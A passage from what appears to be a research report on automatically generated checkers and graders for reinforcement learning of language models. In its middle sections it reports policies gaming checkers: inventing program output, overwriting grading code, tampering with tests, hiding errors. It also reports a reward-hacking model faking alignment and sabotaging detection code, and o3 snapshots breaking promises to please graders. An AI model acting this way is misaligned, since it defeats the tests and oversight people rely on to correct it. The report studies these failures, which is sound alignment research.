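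Wrong answers from a model aren't random either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct answer keys with the model's own mistakes. This lowered scores across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Tests whose outputs come from a majority vote, as in rStar-Coder, can contain such errors.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

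A policy can learn to cause checker errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They modified a perfect checker to also pass any attempt that contained a chosen word.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy rose from about 20% to 85.6% with the perfect checker. It rose to only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

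The policy learned a style of answer that goes with the word, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. After "Certainly" it worked through the sum much as before, but with "python" it wrote a program that it couldn't run and made up the output. Once nearly every attempt contains the word, they all pass, and GRPO has no differences in reward left to learn from. By then, training with "python" had replaced the policy's arithmetic with invented output, while training with "Certainly" had left most of the arithmetic intact.

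This collapse couldn't have been predicted from J. The modified checker never fails a correct answer, so b is 0 and J can't be negative. But using J assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. Here, an attempt containing "python" always passes, while an ordinary attempt passes only if its answer is right, which happens about one time in five early in training.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mostly on how often the untrained model already produces the trigger and on the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that attempts containing it would get from a perfect checker. A common trigger tends to cause collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers that go with bad answers usually disappear during training.

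A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses in only one direction, such as answers that were slightly too high. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but accuracy ended up lower, probably because the policy learned to miss in that direction.

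False rejections were easier to recover from. When the checker failed every correct answer written in English, one model got around it by answering in Chinese, and the other by repeating English words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both eventually improved at arithmetic, though each had also learned an odd habit.

Using a perfect checker in one of every ten steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it in one of every two. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. Few pipelines that generate checkers have a perfect one to use this way.

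These triggers were artificial, but policies have found real ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. In another, a model that could overwrite its grading code did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A policy could similarly exploit a simulated customer whose reactions are predictable.

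Imitation can introduce an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models were first trained to imitate a set of attempts, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the attempts with a more accurate check removed the problem. Many generation pipelines also begin with imitation, and they select the attempts with the same checkers they use later in reinforcement learning.

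### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the effects of naturally occurring checker errors. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, one with the original tests and the other with only the tests added in the extended version.

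The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On new problems, graded with the added tests, they scored 0.20 points lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both sets of models had improved by 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems. The leaky tests exaggerated the models' progress but did not noticeably reduce it.

Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones were actually wrong, but the policy could still learn from those errors. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the added ones, so all the positive advantage went to programs that might well be wrong. However, the share of rewards going to programs that failed the added tests stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.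 On the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different.

A likely explanation is that each gap in the tests was specific to one problem. A program that mishandles an empty list might pass one problem's tests, but the same mistake doesn't help with the next problem. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, "python" worked every time.

The result covers three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. Zhang found no growth in these errors when training continued to 800 steps either, but a stronger model might learn patterns that these did not. A check that takes little compute could help identify problem tasks before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times and ran both sets of tests on the programs. The problems where the two sets disagreed most were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong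 programs.

### What J means for generated checkers

VerifierBench's score is 100 times J, averaged over tasks. The best model in the common setup scored 62.1, or a J of about 0.62. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a J of 0.7 reduced the improvement by about a quarter, and a J of 0.3 reduced it by more than half. If the same pattern holds, the policy would learn noticeably less from every task at a J of 0.62.

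But the average combines two very different groups. The 75 GPT-6 Astra checkers that rejected everything have a J of 0, while the other 147 in that batch have a J of about 0.89, as calculated for this report from Yin and colleagues' published averages.

Under GRPO, a checker that rejects everything makes its task useless for training but doesn't teach the policy anything wrong. A checker that flips a coin also has a J of 0, but it gives mixed rewards in 99% of groups of eight and so pushes the policy in random directions.

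A run with 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task would waste about 350 of its 1,024 rollouts on these checkers. On the other two-thirds of tasks, learning would be only slightly slower than with perfect checkers, provided the errors were random. (Under PPO, the wasted tasks could also do harm.)

The false acceptances are a bigger concern. The 147 remaining checkers accepted about 11% of VerifierBench's attacks. That set of attacks is fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new outputs and is rewarded for whatever passes. Training might go much as it did with the leaky tests if the accepted attacks exploited unrelated gaps, but if one trick worked on many checkers, the policy could learn it as it learned to write "python". Checkers written by one model from one prompt are more likely to share a weakness than tests written by many different people, and J doesn't measure whether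 they do.

Nobody has measured how checker errors affect agents during training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checkers for agents, only audits of fixed attempts. They found only seven studies that tested a defence, during reinforcement learning, against false acceptances a model can learn to exploit, and each covered a single task or a few models. In an audit of graders for tool-using agents, closing known loopholes cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

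### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A learnable error may cause harm beyond the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic training environments where those methods worked. One method was to end the test program early with the exit code for success, so the tests never ran.

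The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had ever rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked better:

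- preventing the cheating in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable

The last measure, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. According to the researchers, a model normally associates cheating with being a bad actor, so learning to cheat also strengthens related behaviour. Permission to cheat weakens that association. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation still led to some unwanted behaviour.

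The experiment used environments with known weaknesses and a model that had learned about the hacks in advance, so it doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. The type of false acceptance may also matter. A program that misses an unusual case but still passes weak tests contains an honest mistake, and Zhang notes that such errors lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider effects. A generated checker could wrongly accept either an agent that overlooks a step by mistake or one that cheats by writing a false success message.

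### Doing whatever the grader seems to want

A policy can also pursue the reward without cheating. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be any automated process that scores the model's work, such as a checker or a judge. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

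To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, while company leaders valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

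The models were snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents. Reading them therefore mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

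A second test used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots followed the grader's preference over that of users or company leaders more often as training continued. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, behaviour changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

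The method identified the right authority in three models that the team had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. But it depends on how well the invented documents work, and the results cover a narrow range of coding tasks. They are also weak evidence about the released o3, which had safety training.

More accurate checkers wouldn't necessarily prevent reward-seeking. When a model learns the wrong goal, developers usually add training tasks where pursuing that goal leads to a low score. But a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores well on every task, even those with perfect checkers. Højmark and colleagues point out that training therefore can't penalize it.

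### More environments and more general strategies

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

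Suppose a developer can run 100,000 rollouts. With ten environments, each gets 10,000, which is plenty for the policy to learn habits that suit each one. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 100, so the policy gets a hundredth as much practice at a habit that helps in a single environment. It can still practice a habit that helps everywhere in all 100,000 rollouts.

The main argument for generating many environments is that training across them reinforces habits that help everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully and testing one's own work. Working out what the checker will accept is just as general. Both approaches earn the reward when the checker is right, but only the second exploits a checker that accepts wrong work, so false acceptances could lead training to favor it. Generated environments may make it easier to work out what the checker will accept if they share a layout,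 a style of task description or a standard way of writing checkers.

No one has tested the prediction on generated environments. ReSyn compared 25, 100 and 400 environments but measured only benchmark scores, and a reward-seeking model could do well on those. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of rollouts on 50, 500 and 5,000 environments, then measure reward-seeking in each copy with Højmark and colleagues' method. Repeating the runs with more and fewer false acceptances would show whether better checkers reduce reward-seeking or only make it harder to detect.

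## Valuable work that generated checkers do not settle

A policy can write a change that fixes a bug and passes every test but that the project would still reject. The evaluation group METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

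The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

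Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Better tests could catch those. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A check of 27 issues found one exception, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that unfair tests are more common among tasks that models often fail. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

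### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that grades code changes by maintainers' standards (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and specified what would stop them from merging a change. A change that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including minor ones.

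Code checks more of this than one might expect:

| Quality | Method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Run hidden tests | Code |
| Clean build, style rules, no damage to existing features | Run the project's own commands | Code |
| Useful tests written by the agent | Run them on the old code, where they must fail | Code |
| Restraint | Limit the files and lines changed, and sometimes ask a model whether the edits stay in the right place | Mostly code |
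| Correct behaviour when solutions can differ widely | A model adapts the tests to the solution's names and wording, then the tests run | Both |
| Readability and design | A model reads the change against a written criterion | A model |

One task in a C++ project requires the agent to send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. For a multi-line warning, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if a maintainer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line. This solution fails a blocking criterion. A program could also search for the pattern, once someone had thought of it.

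Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria per task and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out but an agent can infer. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change can clear every blocking criterion and still lose points for style, so the share of changes that a maintainer would merge is probably higher than the score.

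Grading this carefully takes a lot of human work. The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took more than 40 hours each, or more than 6,000 hours in total, while OpenSWE built its environments for about $20 each. Pipelines like OpenSWE also treat the merged pull request as correct. But in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the original pull request, and Cognition says it often found edge cases in review that the original had missed.

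### What makes a task easy to check

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the result closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, instead of only passing or failing

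Wei expects AI to solve every task that is possible and easy to verify. The essay's main evidence is that most popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions and that models have solved most of those benchmarks. Wei acknowledges that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular, so this is partly a selection effect.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading an unfamiliar program for errors is slow, but running it against good tests written in advance is quick. When a model generates a checker, it does this kind of preparation. The checker can make checking faster and let more checks run at once, but it can't make people agree on what counts as good.

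### Four kinds of task that resist checking

Some questions have no agreed standard for a good answer. Sensible advisers would disagree, for example, about whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city while a parent is ill. A checker could confirm that an answer discusses both the salary and the parent, but a thoughtless answer could do that too. If a judge scores the answers, the policy will learn that judge's opinion. Converting the question into a choice between two labelled answers doesn't solve this, because the label is also an opinion. Code has some of this problem too, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their projects had already merged.

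**Results that arrive late.** Suppose a meal-kit company wants a model to set its monthly price, and measures success by how many customers remain after a year. If one price keeps 70% of customers and another keeps 72%, the company would need about 8,000 customers at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting one training signal from a group of eight rollouts, each with a different price, would take about 64,000 customers and a year.

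Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that a training environment has to allow fresh starts and many attempts. A real company allows neither. Using first-month sign-ups as the measure would give a faster answer, but it would favour a low introductory price even if the customers it attracted soon left. A simulated market would be faster still, but it would have all the weaknesses of simulated customers.

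**Unstated wishes.** A user tells an assistant to move Thursday's meeting to next week. The assistant picks Monday at 8 a.m., when everyone's calendar is free, but the user takes a child to school then and never put it in the calendar. A checker that accepts any free slot passes this choice, while one that requires a particular slot rejects most of the good alternatives.

A pipeline could handle some of these cases by planting evidence of the user's wishes in the environment. If the calendar showed that the user had declined every 8 a.m. invitation for months, the checker could fairly exclude that hour. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria similarly cover only what an agent could infer. When the environment contains no evidence of the wish, the agent may need to ask, and a simulated user who volunteers everything at the start gives it no practice at asking.

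**Quality that the final state doesn't show.** Suppose two agents cancel the same order. One explains that the refund will reach the original card in five to seven days, while the other just writes "Done." The databases are identical, but the second customer may well write again two days later to ask about the money. Most people would agree on which reply is better, and a judge could read the transcripts in seconds, so this case suits Agent World Model's combination of code and a judge.

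### Research that ran but didn't answer the question

Long research projects combine several of these problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the data the model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

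The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, an inference its reviewer called "a huge leap".

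A checker could have caught some of the faults, such as both papers exceeding the conference's nine-page limit. But a checker that reran the experiments would probably have passed both papers, because the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. The experiments were real, and the problem was what the agents chose to test and what they concluded.

Judges appeared to do better. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could serve as a reward. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognizes good research or rejects everything, as a third of GPT-6 Astra's checkers did in VerifierBench. Human reviewers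 would also be a noisy reward. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat on one of the questions. Newer models have come out since.

### The part of research judgement that has a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the narrower skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results once someone else has set the problem. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, and a program scores the final result on hidden data. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial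 prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with human experts by how much computing each needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

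This is good evidence that a program can measure part of what people call research taste. A model that drops a promising idea after one weak test, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, will waste compute or finish with a lower score. But each TasteVal task comes with a number to improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

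The measurement also isn't fully automatic. A model audits every run for cheating, and people confirm what it flags. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on data reserved for validation.

### Dividing the grade between code and a model

Training systems for less checkable work often use code to check the form of a result and a model to judge its content. For slides made by GLM-5, Z.ai used programs that check rendering and layout. Such programs can check whether a text box runs off the page or covers a picture, but not whether a headline follows from the chart beneath it. A policy could also pass an overflow check by hiding the text that didn't fit.

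Xiaomi's team faced the same problem with slides, websites and games. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, when the task is to copy a given design, code does most of the grading by comparing pixels, with some help from a judge. When the policy has to create its own design, there is no reference image, so the team scores each design for basics such as whether it runs and follows the instructions. A grader then compares all the attempts at the same request and rewards the clearly stronger ones.

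For office work, the team splits each task into items that either pass or fail. Code checks facts such as a database value or a file's format, and a model assesses open-ended content. For a sales report, code could confirm that the total matches the database, while a model assessed whether the summary explained the fall in March. If an item gets different verdicts from repeated runs of one judge, or from different judges, its wording may be ambiguous. Consistent verdicts don't show that the items cover the whole task, so a review agent also audits attempts by stronger and weaker models, much as in the team's coding tasks. It then revises items that are too strict or too lenient.

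### Checklists for conversations

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves almost all of the grading to a model. For each turn in existing conversations between users and tool-using assistants, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It gives each question supporting evidence, a weight and any items that must come first. This costs about $0.10 per conversation. During training, a model judge answers the questions, while code only applies the order and adds up the weights. Some tool replies come from recordings, and a simulator generates the rest.

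In one conversation, a user wants to lease a van for at most $500 a month and get a caption to post about it, but the payment turns out to be higher. One checklist item, worth 0.2 of that turn's reward, is whether the assistant offered a cheaper option instead of writing the caption. This is far easier to judge consistently than the reply's helpfulness on a scale of one to ten. But the item is based on what the original assistant happened to do. An assistant that reported the higher payment and asked whether the user still wanted the van would fail it, although some users would prefer that reply.

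Compared with imitation alone, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 8 points on τ²-bench, 10 on BFCL-V4 and 12 on ToolSandbox, another tool-use benchmark. The gains show that checklist rewards can teach tool use without executable software. Zhang, Song and colleagues include tone and helpful suggestions among their reasons for using checklists, but the gains are weaker evidence about these because benchmarks like τ²-bench mainly test whether the agent completed the task.

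Splitting the criteria into many small items helped, but when the team rewarded individual steps separately, errors by the judge and simulator made training less stable. The team therefore judges the small items and combines the results into a reward for a longer stretch of the conversation.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use neither a checker nor a judge. A proposer writes an open-ended question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers without seeing the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

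δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question and hint)]

If the average log-probability drops from −0.6 to −1.0, δ is 0.4. A large δ suggests that the question was hard for the generator and that the hint added information the generator lacked. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties, calculated by code, for long hints and repetitive questions. A 500-character hint, for example, reduces the reward by 0.09.

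The generator then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one. The team discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because large shifts could make training unstable.

Code therefore checks only format, length and repetition, and nothing checks whether the second answer is better. A false hint can change the generator's answer as much as a true one. If the hint gives the wrong date for a treaty, the generator may learn to prefer the wrong date. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the method, but it holds only if the hinted answers are usually better.

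They report gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 on the AIME 2025 maths competition. A program can check the maths answers, so that gain is solid evidence of some improvement in reasoning. The evidence for better open-ended writing still depends on a judge, because AlpacaEval uses one to score responses.

### Do the unchecked parts matter most?

The case for breaking work into checkable parts is stronger than a list of hard examples suggests. FrontierCode uses code to settle much of whether a maintainer would merge a change, which previously looked like a matter of taste. TasteVal did something similar for choosing experiments. A judge's objection can also be turned into a program once someone has stated it precisely, as with the misplaced warning lines.

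Someone still has to choose which parts to check. Alperen Keles, writing about software verification, points out that two people testing the same system wouldn't write the same tests, because each decides which facts are worth checking. Work can also have good parts and still be poor overall. The rejected research papers had real experiments, reproducible results and a literature review that impressed the authors, so they would have scored well on a checklist of those parts.

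Xiaomi's experience suggests that training on the checkable parts of a task also changes the unchecked parts, so grading those only occasionally may not be enough. Policies trained on test results without a model comparing their patches increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added code for situations that might never arise. Such changes can make a test more likely to pass but the software harder to maintain. Adding the model's comparison led to smaller, more precise patches. In a separate run on coding tasks alone, it also kept the pass rate rising for longer.

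*MiMo-V2.6* describes two ways of adding a model's opinion without letting it overrule the tests. For some of the easier tasks, the reward is

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

A patch that passes the tests earns the product of its two scores, so 0.8 for the solution and 0.9 for the way the agent worked gives 0.72. A patch that fails the tests earns zero, however elegant it is. Groups in which every attempt passes can now also provide a signal, because the model's scores still differ.

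For the other coding tasks, a grader ranks the passing attempts and shifts credit towards the better ones. Suppose four of eight attempts pass. Before the adjustment, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5, since this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the grader gives two of the passes half weight, their advantages fall to +0.33 and those of the other two rise to +0.67. The total for the passes stays the same, and each failure stays at −0.5. A grading error can therefore misrank a passing attempt, but it can't make a failed attempt count as a pass.
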